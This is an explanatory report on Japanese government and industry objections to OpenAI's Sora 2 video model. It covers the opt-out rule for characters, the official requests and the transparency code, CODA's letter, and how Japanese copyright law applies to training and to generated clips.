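# Japan's objections to OpenAI's Sora 2: the government's requests, the CODA letter and OpenAI's response

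## The Sora 2 launch and the rule that let users generate Japanese characters

Sora 2 was an AI model that turned a written description into a short video with sound. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, released it on 30 September 2025, along with a social app called Sora, and has since withdrawn it. Within a day of the release, users were posting clips of Pikachu, Mario and other characters that belong to Japanese companies.

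OpenAI's launch policy let users generate a fictional character unless the character's owner had objected. Two Japanese bodies contacted OpenAI about the resulting clips. The Intellectual Property Strategy Promotion Secretariat (the IP Secretariat), an office of Japan's Cabinet Office, asked the company on the government's behalf to avoid infringing copyright. The Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), an anti-piracy body of publishers, studios, broadcasters and game companies, wrote a letter on behalf of its members.

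### From a prompt to a clip

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), mainly emphasized physical realism. When a basketball player in a Sora 2 video missed a shot, the ball bounced off the backboard, where older models might have moved it into the hoop. The model also produced dialogue and sound effects in time with the picture, and could follow instructions across several shots. OpenAI recommended it for "realistic, cinematic, and anime styles." Although a style is different from a character, OpenAI was offering the look of Japanese animation from the first day.

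The app resembled TikTok, except that the model generated every video. Users scrolled through a feed, reworked each other's clips and could insert themselves into a scene after briefly recording their face and voice, a feature OpenAI called a "cameo." Access was free, by invitation, and at first limited to the United States and Canada. The app launched in Japan on 29 October, according to BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets*. Presumably, then, most Sora clips of Japanese characters in the first month came from North America, and most people in Japan saw them on X and other networks.

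Suppose a user asked Sora 2 for a clip of Pikachu, the yellow mascot of the Pokémon games, shoplifting in a drugstore. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a technical document on the model's risks and safeguards, automatic classifiers first checked the prompt and could block it. If the prompt passed, the model made the video, and a second set of checks covered the frames, a transcript of the audio and a text description of the scene. A clip that passed both rounds went to the user. OpenAI stressed in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that nothing reached the feed unless the user chose to publish it. The user could also download the clip, with a moving watermark, and post it elsewhere.

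OpenAI had built checks that could refuse a request. In the company's own tests, they caught between 95.1 and 99.7 percent of unsafe material, depending on the category. The categories were sexual content, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism, but not copyright, and the system card does not mention fictional characters. OpenAI said at launch that Sora blocked attempts to imitate living artists or existing musical works, so music had by default the kind of protection that owners of cartoon characters had to request.

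### Opt-out and opt-in

An opt-out rule lets users generate a character such as Pikachu unless its owner has objected, while an opt-in rule lets them do so only if its owner has agreed.

| | Opt-out | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Types the prompt, gets the clip and can post it, as long as no objection is on file | Gets the clip only if Pikachu's owner has agreed |
| OpenAI | Generates Pikachu until an objection arrives, then blocks him | Blocks Pikachu until it has the owner's agreement |
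| Pikachu's owner | Has to learn of the rule and file an objection to keep him out | Can keep him out by doing nothing |

An opt-out rule treats owners who say nothing as if they had consented. Some will be silent because they like the free publicity, but others will never have heard of the policy. Rachel Barkin pointed out in *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* that OpenAI had written to large agencies and studios, and that smaller creators might know nothing about the policy. In remarks his firm reproduced in Haynes Boone's *Bloom in CNBC on OpenAI's Copyright Gamble* (2025), the copyright lawyer Jason Bloom called an opt-out rule unusual because using a protected work typically requires explicit permission first.

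Both rules, as defined here, apply to what this report calls the output stage, when the finished model generates a video and the video is published. During the earlier training stage, a developer copies and analyses a great many works to build the model. In the Pikachu example, the output stage begins when the user types the prompt. By then training is over, and the model has already learned to draw a convincing Pikachu from whatever footage was used. If Pikachu's owner objects in October, OpenAI can filter Pikachu out of new videos, but the filter doesn't change the trained model.

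OpenAI disclosed little about the training stage. The system card lists publicly available internet material, material obtained through partners, and material from users and OpenAI's own trainers, but it names no films, series or games. Barkin treats training and output separately under American law because a court could find the training lawful and the resulting video unlawful. The discussion of CODA's letter considers whether either infringed copyright in Japan.

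Some of the coverage blurred this distinction. *Why are Disney and Marvel protected, but Japanese IPs aren't?*, an article on Automaton, a site that covers Japanese games, described Sora's opt-out as a rule about using works for training. OpenAI's own statements covered only the blocking of characters in Sora. An owner who opted out could expect its character to disappear from new clips, but OpenAI did not promise in those statements to remove the owner's works from the training data.

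### What OpenAI told rightsholders

On 29 September, shortly before Sora 2 launched, the Wall Street Journal reported that it would create videos with copyrighted material unless rightsholders opted out, and that OpenAI had spent the previous week notifying talent agencies and studios. Reuters relayed the story in *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (2025). The animation news site Cartoon Brew noted that copyright owners were now included by default, whether or not they knew about it, and that many artists had hoped OpenAI would ask permission first.

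 The phrase in quotation marks is a loose rendering; Cartoon Brew's exact words were "or whether they even know about it."

The opt-out rule applied to cartoon characters but not to real people. The system card says that Sora 2 blocked public figures and other real people unless they had consented through the cameo feature. Accounts of what OpenAI told Hollywood differ. Lee and Masunaga's *Hollywood-AI battle heats up, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights* cites two unnamed sources who said that actors, too, would be included unless they opted out. OpenAI disputed this and said it had always meant to give actors control over their likenesses. According to Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out*, The Hollywood Reporter found that OpenAI had told some rightsholders they must opt out and told others the opposite.

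OpenAI openly defended the choice at first. It told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2025), that it knew copyrighted material was appearing and felt that allowing it gave users more freedom. Varun Shetty, its head of media partnerships, said fans wanted to play with "stories, characters, and worlds they love." In Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies*, he added that competitors were doing the same and OpenAI had to keep up. On 3 October, hours after Newcomer published those remarks, chief executive Sam Altman announced a move towards opt-in.

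Copyright owners had to ask for each character to be excluded. OpenAI told The Guardian that owners could report infringement through a "copyright disputes form" but that no artist or studio could have a blanket opt-out (*OpenAI Promises More 'Granular Control' to Copyright Owners*). Barkin describes the requests as covering specific characters or particular videos. If so, a form that named Pikachu would not have covered Charizard, another Pokémon that soon appeared in the feed. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood's Uneasy Alliance With AI* called the work onerous and said that no company had the staff for it. That seems fair for a publisher with decades of series, and a publisher in Tokyo would have had to do this work for an app that was not yet available in Japan.

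### The clips

Many of the first day's videos used characters from Japanese games. Gizmodo's *The First 24 Hours of Sora 2* reported that clips of Sonic the Hedgehog, Pikachu and Solid Snake, the hero of the Metal Gear series, had already spread beyond the app. One user posted a Metal Gear parody on 1 October with an apology to the series' creator, Hideo Kojima. 404 Media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* describes videos in the app of Pikachu stealing Poké Balls from a CVS drugstore, Mario shaking hands with Goku from Dragon Ball, and Charizard signing the Declaration of Independence.

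Anime clips followed, including a reel that went viral among Japanese users of X and strung together fake scenes from Dragon Ball, Naruto, Demon Slayer, Tokyo Ghoul and Studio Ghibli's film *Spirited Away*, according to Automaton. Heise's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos* also lists One Piece. eWeek's *Japan's Top Studios Challenge OpenAI's Sora 2* mentions mashups made from prompts that never named the originals, which a filter that only looked for character names would miss.

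These reports establish that Sora 2 could generate the characters and that people enjoyed generating them. But they can't be used to estimate what share of all Sora videos contained Japanese characters, because reporters described the videos that happened to appear in their feeds, and the most recognisable clips spread most widely.

### Shiozaki's test

Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawyer and member of Japan's House of Representatives for the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, tried the model himself. On 2 October, according to *Japan sends warning to OpenAI over Sora 2 anime videos*, he called the result a serious legal and political problem. He also wondered on X why Disney and Marvel characters would not appear. In a fuller account, translated in Neowin's *"Stop ripping off manga and anime," Japan's government warns OpenAI*, he wrote that the model produced one popular anime character after another,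 at a quality he could not tell from the originals, but did not produce Mickey Mouse or Superman. He saw this as an imbalance that hurt Japanese creators and suggested that the government use its new AI law.

According to Automaton, the Japanese news site ITmedia got a similar result. A prompt with "Snow White" triggered a warning about safety standards, while prompts for Dragon Ball and Demon Slayer went through.

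This is weak evidence for a general rule, because it comes from one politician and one newsroom that each tried a few prompts, and OpenAI was changing its filters that same week. The 404 Media reporter also saw SpongeBob, Cartman from South Park, and Rick and Morty in the feed alongside Pikachu, so the filters did not simply block American characters and allow Japanese ones.

Objections explain more of the pattern. Disney had opted out, according to a Reuters report cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*, and users could not generate Spider-Man or Darth Vader, both Disney properties. The opt-out would also account for Mickey Mouse and Snow White. It seems to conflict with the ban on blanket opt-outs, unless Disney listed its characters one by one or OpenAI made an exception. The block was also incomplete. After OpenAI had tightened its filters, TheWrap's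 reporter could still generate Star Wars fighters, along with a dancing Godzilla.

It is harder to explain why Sora blocked Superman. He belongs to Warner Bros. Discovery, which told Lee and Masunaga that owners do not need to opt out to prevent infringement, and which had complained to OpenAI that the guardrails were failing to block Rick and Morty. Warner may have objected to Superman in particular, or OpenAI may have blocked him without being asked. Testing these explanations would require running the same prompts many times for similarly famous Japanese and American characters, and knowing which owners had objected. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

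Heise reported that it was unclear whether any Japanese companies were among those OpenAI warned in September. If none were, Disney had about a week to object before launch, while Pokémon's owners had only the news reports to alert them. The imbalance Shiozaki noticed could then have arisen even if the filters treated every objection alike.

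## What the Japanese government asked for and what power it had

On 6 October 2025, six days after Sora 2 launched, the IP Secretariat contacted OpenAI online and asked it to avoid infringing copyright. Minoru Kiuchi, then minister for intellectual property and AI strategy, made the request public at a press conference on 10 October. Masaaki Taira, the digital minister, also spoke about Sora 2, on 7 and 12 October, but he and Kiuchi described different things.

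| Date | Who | What he said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | IP Secretariat | Asked OpenAI to avoid copyright infringement |
| 7 October | Taira, at a press conference | Said OpenAI would have to comply with Japanese rules |
| 10 October | Kiuchi, at a press conference | Disclosed the request of 6 October |
| 12 October | Taira, on the television network TBS | Said the government had asked for opt-in and for a way to request deletion |

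### What the request contained

Kiuchi called anime and manga "irreplaceable treasures" and said the government had asked OpenAI "not to engage in any actions that could constitute copyright infringement," in Comics Beat's translation. This request was very general and did not cover opt-in, training data or payment. OpenAI could have kept its launch policy and maintained that it infringed nothing because it removed characters on request. Kiuchi also promised to take into account "the situation of businesses that use AI," according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025), which suggests that he did not want a confrontation.

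Taira had been somewhat firmer three days earlier. According to an archived summary of the Digital Agency's *Minister Taira's Press Conference* (2025), he said the government would require OpenAI to comply with Japanese regulations but also stressed that technology companies should follow rules voluntarily. The Decoder reported that he warned of possible consequences if OpenAI did nothing.

Taira described the government's specific requests in a television appearance. According to The Japan Times, he said the government had asked OpenAI to switch from opt-out to opt-in and to let owners request the deletion of content, and that OpenAI had complied on deletion. He also said there needed to be a mechanism for compensating owners, but the newspaper reported this as his view, not as a request to OpenAI.

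It is hard to tell how much OpenAI conceded. It already had a form for reporting infringement when Sora 2 launched, so the new deletion measures may have added little. On 3 October, three days before the Secretariat's request, Altman had also announced a move towards opt-in.

The Cabinet Office does not appear to have published the request. Kiuchi may have summarized a detailed document in one sentence, or officials may have raised opt-in and deletion with OpenAI separately. Kiuchi is the better authority on what the Secretariat sent, because intellectual property was his portfolio and not Taira's. A minister said the government had asked for opt-in, but the request of 6 October may not have included it.

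### Article 16

The Secretariat made a request, which OpenAI could refuse without breaking any rule. It had no power to issue a binding order, which requires a law that authorises it and usually carries a penalty for disobeying. Heise wrote that Japan had no legal basis for its call to OpenAI, which is slightly misleading, because officials need no special power to make a request. OpenAI's liability for any copyright infringement did not depend on how it answered the Secretariat.

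The AI Promotion Act was the most obvious source of government power over OpenAI, but it had been in force for only a month. Parliament passed it in May 2025 to encourage the development and use of AI. Under Article 16, the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, consider countermeasures, and give companies guidance and advice. The Act contains no fines.

Shiozaki, the ruling-party politician who had tested Sora 2, wanted the government to use this article. According to Neowin, he proposed asking OpenAI to explain the model's basic specifications, its filtering measures and its record of responding to deletion requests. An account of the filters might have explained why Sora 2 blocked Mickey Mouse and Superman but generated characters from Dragon Ball. The deletion record would have shown how quickly OpenAI acted when a Japanese company complained.

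The government does not appear to have opened an Article 16 investigation into Sora 2. Even if it had, OpenAI could have answered partially or not at all without legal consequences. An investigation would have differed from the 6 October request mainly in having a formal legal basis and a list of questions, which would have made a refusal more conspicuous.

### The argument over soft law

Lawyers call this kind of guidance "soft law", meaning rules that companies should follow but that no authority enforces. On 24 October the Secretariat reconvened its study group on intellectual property and AI, a panel of academics, lawyers and company representatives that had last met in April 2024. At the meeting, several members asked whether soft law had worked, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era (8th Meeting)* (2025).

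The most troubled member was Fukuda of the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks. He had sat on several government panels, hoping to win public trust in AI without slowing research. Now he wondered whether Japanese developers' caution had held back their own country's technology while a foreign company went ahead without the same care. He asked whether the existing guidelines had been good enough if a company could release a model that encouraged infringement and remedy it afterwards with an opt-out.

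Hirohiko Nakahara, the head of the Secretariat, replied that as far as he knew, no Japanese guideline permitted opt-out at the output stage. He added that an AI company that set up no guardrails could itself be liable for infringing videos under guidance the Agency for Cultural Affairs had issued the year before. Nakahara went well beyond Kiuchi's statement by addressing the opt-out rule directly, but he was describing the guidelines to a panel and did not say that OpenAI had broken the law.

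Fukuda's complaint seems to me the most serious one against soft law, because a company that follows voluntary guidelines spends money and gives up features, while a competitor that ignores them does neither. Kensaku Fukui, a copyright lawyer on the panel, said it was unclear whether OpenAI's opt-out worked. He told the meeting that ChatGPT would still draw exact likenesses of famous Japanese characters if asked, and said the larger problem was how to get a company worth about 75 trillion yen to take Japan's debates into account.

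Other members thought binding rules could do more harm than good. Naoaki Okazaki, who builds language models at the Institute of Science Tokyo, wanted to treat the deliberate imitation of anime separately from ordinary AI research. He said language models learn from trillions of words, and developers often can't tell which source produced a given answer. A law requiring them to trace the source so that its author could be paid might slow research without getting authors any money. The law professor Yoshiyuki Tamura warned against introducing binding rules too early, partly because younger creators were already using AI and might come to want different rules than established creators do.

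Rightsholders were less patient than the government. On 31 October Shueisha, the publisher of One Piece and Naruto, issued *On Responding to Rights Infringement Using Generative AI* (2025), a statement calling for protection beyond opt-out, ways to compensate or otherwise help rights owners, and a national response that included legislation.

By then Japan had a new cabinet under Sanae Takaichi, and Kimi Onoda was minister for AI strategy. On 4 November she attended a meeting of the government's AI expert panel. Yohei Sadoshima, who runs Cork, an agency for manga artists and novelists, told the panel that Japanese publishers, studios and game companies had done little more than raise the problem, while American AI companies were shaping the rules through court cases. He said that leaving matters to private companies would take too long and that the state had to decide how to deal with American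 and Chinese AI content. In her closing remarks, Onoda agreed that private companies could not handle the copyright problem alone, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy Expert Panel (2nd Meeting)* (2025). She said the government should consider how to respond to developments abroad, but announced no measures.

The panel returned to the subject on 5 December. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, wanted the government to clarify how its planned AI guidelines related to Article 16 and to monitor whether companies followed them. Yosuke Okada, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, warned against leaving only Japanese firms heavily regulated. Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI Safety Institute, wanted to strengthen the guidelines first while studying changes to the law. The Secretariat also preferred to start with guidelines, according to the Cabinet Office's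 *AI Strategy Expert Panel (3rd Meeting)* (2025), and said it needed to win public understanding for them.

Owners could still sue for copyright infringement, so the charge that this left them without a remedy is too strong. But they lacked information. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer on the study group, had pointed out in October that owners can hardly enforce their rights if training remains a black box. He wanted the government to work out what a binding disclosure law would look like in case things got worse, though he did not want one passed yet.

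### The transparency code

Nakahara had told the study group in October that the Secretariat was considering a guideline on disclosure. It released a draft in December 2025 and took comments until 26 January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026) reported that the government adopted the final version on 25 August 2026. In the official provisional translation, the Cabinet Office's guideline is titled *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*.

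The code isn't binding. It uses "comply or explain," a method borrowed from corporate governance. A company that accepts the code either follows each principle or publishes its reasons for not doing so. The code covers foreign companies if they offer their services in Japan, but it would presumably have applied to Sora only once the app launched there.

Much of what Shiozaki had wanted to ask OpenAI appears in the code as a general expectation.

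| What Shiozaki wanted from OpenAI | What the code expects of AI companies |
|---|---|
| Basic specifications | Publish an outline of the model's design, its training process and the kinds of data used |
| Filtering measures | Use technical measures to prevent infringing output as far as possible, and publish an outline of them |
| Record of deletion responses | Set up a contact point for owners and keep records of the responses |

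Companies may withhold trade secrets and security information. They also only need to keep records of their responses to owners, not disclose them, whereas Shiozaki wanted to see OpenAI's records.

Under a second principle, an owner who is suing or preparing to sue can ask a developer whether particular web addresses are in its training data. The owner must give its grounds, state its purpose and promise not to use the answer for anything else. The developer has to check only information it can easily access. Under a footnote, an owner who finds a lookalike video generally cannot ask whether the work itself was collected. If Pikachu's owner knew only that a video model draws a convincing Pikachu, it would first have to guess which pages the developer had copied.

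Both sides had objected to the draft. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, called for a lighter burden in its *Draft Comments on the Principle Code* (2026), with companies allowed to use their existing corporate reports for the disclosures. It also found it unclear what would count as a good enough reason for not complying, and asked which article of the AI Promotion Act the code was based on. The final statement of purpose still refers only to the "spirit" of the Act.

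Publishers wanted much more. In *On the Draft Principle Code* (2026), the Japan Book Publishers Association and two other publishing bodies argued that commercial developers should in principle train only on works they had licensed. They also called for stronger filters against lookalike characters and asked the state to press foreign companies as hard as domestic ones. CODA submitted its own paper to the study group in April, according to the Cabinet Office's *Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era (11th Meeting)* (2026). The final code includes an expectation that companies will filter their output, but it doesn't require a licence for training.

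The Secretariat's draft, the Cabinet Office's *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, cited the EU's AI Act, which is binding, as one of its reference points. The final statement of purpose omits the Act. Officials said this was partly because the code was only soft law, according to the Cabinet Office's *Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era (13th Meeting)* (2026).

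The pressure the code puts on companies depends largely on publicity. The Secretariat publishes a list of companies that accept it, with links to their disclosures. *Generative AI IP Principle Code* (Watanabe, 2026), a seminar paper for corporate lawyers, argued that companies could not ignore the code because customers and business partners would see how they had responded. It added that a company without a system for answering queries could not use that as an excuse, and would have to say when it would have one. Such publicity may well matter to a Japanese software firm that sells to cautious corporate clients. I doubt it would have mattered much to OpenAI in October 2025, when people around the world could already see what Sora 2 was generating.

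The Secretariat does not review the disclosures or answer third parties' questions about them, so owners have to find any false or empty statements themselves. *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) reported public scepticism in Japan over the code's non-binding status. When the government adopted the code, Onoda, by then also the minister for intellectual property strategy, left room for further measures "depending on the situation". The government's annual intellectual property plan, published in June, already included work on stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement, according to *Japan's 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026).

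The Secretariat began accepting filings on 26 October 2026. *Five Companies File on First Day of Generative AI IP Code* (Akinai, 2026) reported that the five included Google, SB Intuitions and ABEJA. Google and ABEJA said they would not answer owners' queries about individual web addresses. ABEJA's chief executive, Yosuke Okada, had told the study group a year earlier that developers train on large ready-made datasets and could not realistically trace every item in them. Under comply or explain, both companies may refuse if they give their reasons.

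## CODA's letter and the argument that training and opt-out infringe copyright

CODA wrote to OpenAI on 27 October 2025, three weeks after the IP Secretariat did. Its letter raised the issue of whether OpenAI could train Sora 2 on Japanese works without permission, which was missing from Kiuchi's account of the government's request. CODA announced the letter the next day, although the Japanese version of the announcement, *Written Request Submitted to OpenAI on the Operation of Sora 2* (2025), is dated 28 October 2024.

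CODA dates from 2002, when the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Agency for Cultural Affairs called for a body to promote Japanese content abroad and fight piracy. Member companies sit on its committees for joint enforcement and legal affairs, according to CODA's *Organization overview*. In May 2025, for example, nine companies attended the first meeting of a new committee on fake character goods. Fumio Yoshimura, a representative director of CODA and president of the film company Toei, spoke at the meeting, according to CODA's announcement. CODA sent the Sora 2 letter at its members' request but did not say which members had asked.

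### What CODA asked for

CODA (2025) summarised the letter in an English press release. It made two requests:

1. OpenAI should not use CODA members' content for machine learning without their permission.
2. OpenAI should respond sincerely when members complain or inquire about infringement in Sora 2's videos.

The summary contains no deadline, threat of a lawsuit or demand for money. CODA criticised the opt-out rule but did not ask OpenAI to replace it with opt-in. Its request that OpenAI respond sincerely to complaints was close to what OpenAI had already promised through its copyright disputes form. The request about training went further, but CODA did not ask OpenAI to delete or retrain its existing model.

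CODA found that many Sora 2 clips closely resembled Japanese works, and concluded that OpenAI had trained the model on those works. It argued that when a model reproduces particular works, the copying done in training may itself infringe copyright. It also said that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance, and that letting owners object later does not remove liability.

### From resemblance to training

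In its English release, CODA wrote that "a large portion" of Sora 2's output resembles Japanese content, but in the Japanese version it wrote only that "many" videos do. News reports support the weaker Japanese wording. CODA published no count of these videos, though how often a model produces lookalikes matters legally.

A model that draws Charizard from his name alone has almost certainly learned from pictures of him, so the clips are good evidence of what was in the training data. The evidence is weaker when the user also supplies a picture. According to the minutes of the government's study group on 24 October, Kiyoshi Shin, who runs a company that makes games with AI, said that the newest image models can keep a character consistent from a single reference image.

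Even a clip generated from a text prompt alone doesn't show what OpenAI copied. The model might have learned Charizard from an official trailer, a pirated episode, a fan's drawing or a photograph of a toy, and these can have different copyright owners. An owner who sued could ask a Japanese court to order OpenAI to produce documents, but Japan has no broad American-style discovery, according to the Japanese chapter of the legal guide Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, written by the law firm Abe, Ikubo & Katayama.

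### Article 30-4 and the enjoyment test

The main obstacle to CODA's claim about training is Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act. Copying a work normally requires the owner's permission, even for internal use at a company. But Article 30-4 lets anyone use a work without permission, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy the ideas and feelings it expresses nor to let others enjoy them. It lists data analysis as an example of such a use.

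Enjoyment here means satisfying an intellectual or emotional desire by watching, reading or listening to the work. A company that photographs a painting to test a new camera copies the painting without enjoying it. The painter loses nothing, because the company would not have paid to look at it. The same reasoning applies to a developer that extracts statistical patterns from many films.

Tatsuhiro Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University, writes in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan* that Japan passed the first version of this exception in 2009, before any other country had one. He has called the country a "machine-learning paradise." The current version covers commercial training and, unlike EU law, gives owners no right to opt out. Three days before CODA's letter, Ueno reminded the study group that developers in Japan can train on works without permission or payment.

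CODA's request about training therefore asked for more than Japanese law usually gives. *General Understanding on AI and Copyright* (2024), the fullest official reading of Article 30-4, concludes that an owner's objection does not by itself take a work outside the exception. A subcommittee that advises the Agency for Cultural Affairs wrote the guidance, which does not bind the courts.

A developer loses the exception if it has an enjoyment purpose alongside the analysis. The subcommittee's clearest example is extra training meant to make an existing model output the protected expression of the works used in that training. A developer might do this by deliberately overfitting the model, which means training it so closely on certain works that it reproduces them.

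CODA would therefore have to show what OpenAI intended when it trained Sora 2. According to the subcommittee, producing lookalikes is ordinarily not enough on its own to infer that a model was trained for an enjoyment purpose. If the model produces them "remarkably frequently," in Ueno's translation, a court may treat this as one sign of such a purpose. Ueno, who sat on the subcommittee, got the word "remarkably" added. An earlier draft referred only to frequent lookalikes, and he objected that developers might feel they had to prevent these to rely on the exception.

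Under a footnote, frequent outputs that resemble existing works do not count against the developer if users were trying to produce them, which makes CODA's task even harder. Many of the best-known Sora 2 clips probably fall into this category, since a user is unlikely to get a clip of Pikachu in a drugstore without asking for one.

OpenAI's own statements might be better evidence. Its head of media partnerships had said that fans wanted to play with characters they loved, and the company recommended Sora 2 for anime styles. The subcommittee accepted that events after training can help prove the developer's purpose during training. But a company can want its model to draw in an anime style, which copyright does not protect, without wanting it to reproduce Goku. Records of how OpenAI chose its training footage would be much stronger evidence of its purpose, but none are public.

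CODA's claim that such copying "may" infringe is defensible, but it does not address the purpose of the copying. Some scholars would reject even this cautious claim, arguing that data analysis can never have an enjoyment purpose because the statute lists it as an example of use without one. Ueno finds the subcommittee's reading understandable, since a separate provision, Article 47-5, deals with analysis that leads to the display of parts of a work.

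### Harm to the owner, and pirated copies

Article 30-4 also has a proviso that the exception does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner." The subcommittee asked whether a use competes with the owner's market for the work or blocks a future market for it. The agreed example of such prejudice is copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis.

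This would help CODA's members most if they sold organised collections of anime footage to AI developers. Even then, in Ueno's reading, the proviso would protect the database, not the individual films in it. Chambers found few public examples of training licences in Japan and no established market practice.

Several members of the subcommittee wanted a broader proviso, which they thought might apply when a model floods the market with work in one artist's style and takes away demand for the original. The prevailing view was that copyright law does not address this harm if the new works copy only the style. Sora 2's clips often copied the characters themselves, so CODA did not need to win the argument about style, but a copyright owner can already challenge such clips at the output stage.

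The lawyer Atsushi Okada said at the study group that training on pirated copies is not necessarily illegal on that ground alone. CODA, an anti-piracy body, would therefore not necessarily have a stronger case if OpenAI had trained on pirated episodes. The law professor Yoshiyuki Tamura defended this feature of Japanese law, pointing out that the internet is full of old films, pictures and texts uploaded without permission, whose owners are indifferent or impossible to find. A rule against training on any unauthorised copy would exclude all of them along with the pirate sites. He was more willing to withdraw the exception from developers that bypass a standard technical signal against training.

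The subcommittee was stricter about developers that knowingly collect data from pirate sites. It said they should firmly refrain from doing so, and that knowingly using such data makes them more likely to be liable if the finished model produces infringing material. Proof that OpenAI knowingly used pirated anime might therefore strengthen a claim about Sora 2's clips more than a claim about its training.

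### Whether Japanese law reaches the training

All of this assumes that Japanese law governs how OpenAI trained Sora 2, which is doubtful. The subcommittee thought Japanese law more likely to apply if the program collecting the training data runs on a server in Japan. Nothing in CODA's release suggests that OpenAI copied anything in Japan. If OpenAI did the copying in the United States, an American court would probably ask whether it was fair use, a flexible exception to copyright. Article 30-4 would then be irrelevant, both as an obstacle for CODA and as a defence for OpenAI.

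Chambers sees some movement towards a wider reach for Japanese law. It reads a March 2025 Supreme Court ruling, in a case brought by the video company Dwango, as allowing Japanese law to apply to an act partly completed abroad if its substance takes place in Japan. But that case concerned patents, not copyright, and the approach would fit a clip delivered to a viewer in Japan much better than copying done months earlier on a foreign server.

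No Japanese court appears to have settled how Article 30-4 applies to a model like Sora 2. As of September 2026, Chambers knew of few, if any, decisions on models that memorise works or produce close copies. The most closely watched cases were suits against Perplexity, an American AI search company, by the Yomiuri Shimbun group and, jointly, by the Asahi Shimbun and the Nikkei. The newspapers allege that Perplexity used paywalled articles and ignored machine-readable signals not to collect them. A ruling could clarify the proviso, but the cases concern news articles retrieved to answer questions, rather than a video model that has learned to generate characters such as Pikachu.

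### Infringement at the output stage

CODA had a stronger case against the clips themselves. People watch a Dragon Ball clip to enjoy it, so Article 30-4 does not protect generating and publishing one. A Japanese court would ask whether the clip is similar to an existing work and whether its maker relied on that work.

A clip is similar to an original work if viewers can directly perceive the essential features of the work's expression in it. A recognisable Goku shares protected expression with Dragon Ball, while an unfamiliar hero with spiky hair and large eyes has only its style.

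Reliance is what separates copying from coincidence. The subcommittee adapted the test to cases in which the user of an AI model may not know what the model has learned:

| Did the user know the work? | Was the work in the training data? | Did the user rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either way | Yes. Typing the title or a similar proper name can be enough to show it |
| No | Yes | Usually presumed, unless safeguards ensure that the model cannot output the work's protected expression |
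| No | No | No. The resemblance is a coincidence |

The middle row could apply to mashups made from prompts that never named the originals. A user might infringe without realising it. The copyright owner could stop the user from showing the clip, but could get damages only if the user acted intentionally or negligently.

CODA's point about prior permission is largely right at this stage. Japan has no general fair use exception. Article 47-5 allows minor uses, such as the snippet beside a search result, but the subcommittee thought it would not cover a new image that incorporates an existing picture's protected expression. Another exception may cover someone who makes a clip purely for private viewing, but it no longer applies once they post the clip. An owner who doesn't know about OpenAI's form has not given permission, and blocking the character in November does not make a clip posted in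 October lawful.

OpenAI's liability for that clip is less clear. The user is normally liable, as the person who made it. But Japanese courts sometimes treat a company as the infringer when somebody else performed the physical act, and the subcommittee applied this doctrine to AI. A company is more likely to be liable if its model often produces infringing material, or if it knew the model was very likely to do so and did nothing to prevent it. Effective safeguards make liability less likely.

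OpenAI had told NPR that it knew copyrighted material was appearing, which would help a copyright owner prove knowledge. Frequency is harder to prove because lookalikes of Japanese characters might be a small share of all Sora 2 videos but a large share of those whose prompts named such a character, and it is unclear from the guidance which share counts. If the overall rate is low, OpenAI will probably escape liability even when a user intends to infringe.

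CODA's argument also leaves out one way the opt-out could help OpenAI. Although an owner's failure to object is no defence, once OpenAI has blocked a character on request, it can cite the block as a safeguard, and a court would be less likely to hold it responsible for the few clips that still get through.

### The Pikachu clip

Suppose a user in Tokyo typed "Pikachu shoplifting in a drugstore" after the app reached Japan on 29 October, and posted the result. The character is recognisably Pikachu, and the user asked for him by name, so the copyright owner could easily show similarity and reliance. The owner could have the clip taken down and claim damages from the user. The sum would probably be modest, because Japanese courts award lost profits or a reasonable royalty but not punitive damages.

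The owner of Pikachu would have a plausible but uncertain case against OpenAI. It would argue that OpenAI knew Sora 2 could generate Pikachu and chose to allow this until somebody complained. The subcommittee thought that if the owner won, a court could order OpenAI to prevent further Pikachu clips, though Chambers considers it unsettled whether judges would go as far as requiring filters. The owner might also get Pikachu removed from datasets that OpenAI was likely to use again. A court would normally refuse to order the destruction of Sora 2, since the model can produce many videos that don't infringe copyright.

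If the user lived in Ohio and posted the clip on X, the case for applying Japanese law to OpenAI would be weaker, even if thousands of people in Japan saw it. The subcommittee's examples of a link to Japan include an AI service that transmits the infringing material to users there, but not a clip that a user abroad reposts on another network. Most of the clips that prompted CODA's letter were probably reposted this way.

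### The joint statement

On 31 October, four days after CODA's letter, 17 companies and two associations representing animation companies and manga artists published their *Joint Statement on Creation and Rights in the Age of Generative AI* (2025). The companies included the publishers Kodansha, Shogakukan and Kadokawa and the game maker Square Enix. The signatories wanted AI companies to obtain the necessary permission at both the training and output stages, to be open about their training data, and to pay fairly when an owner grants a licence.

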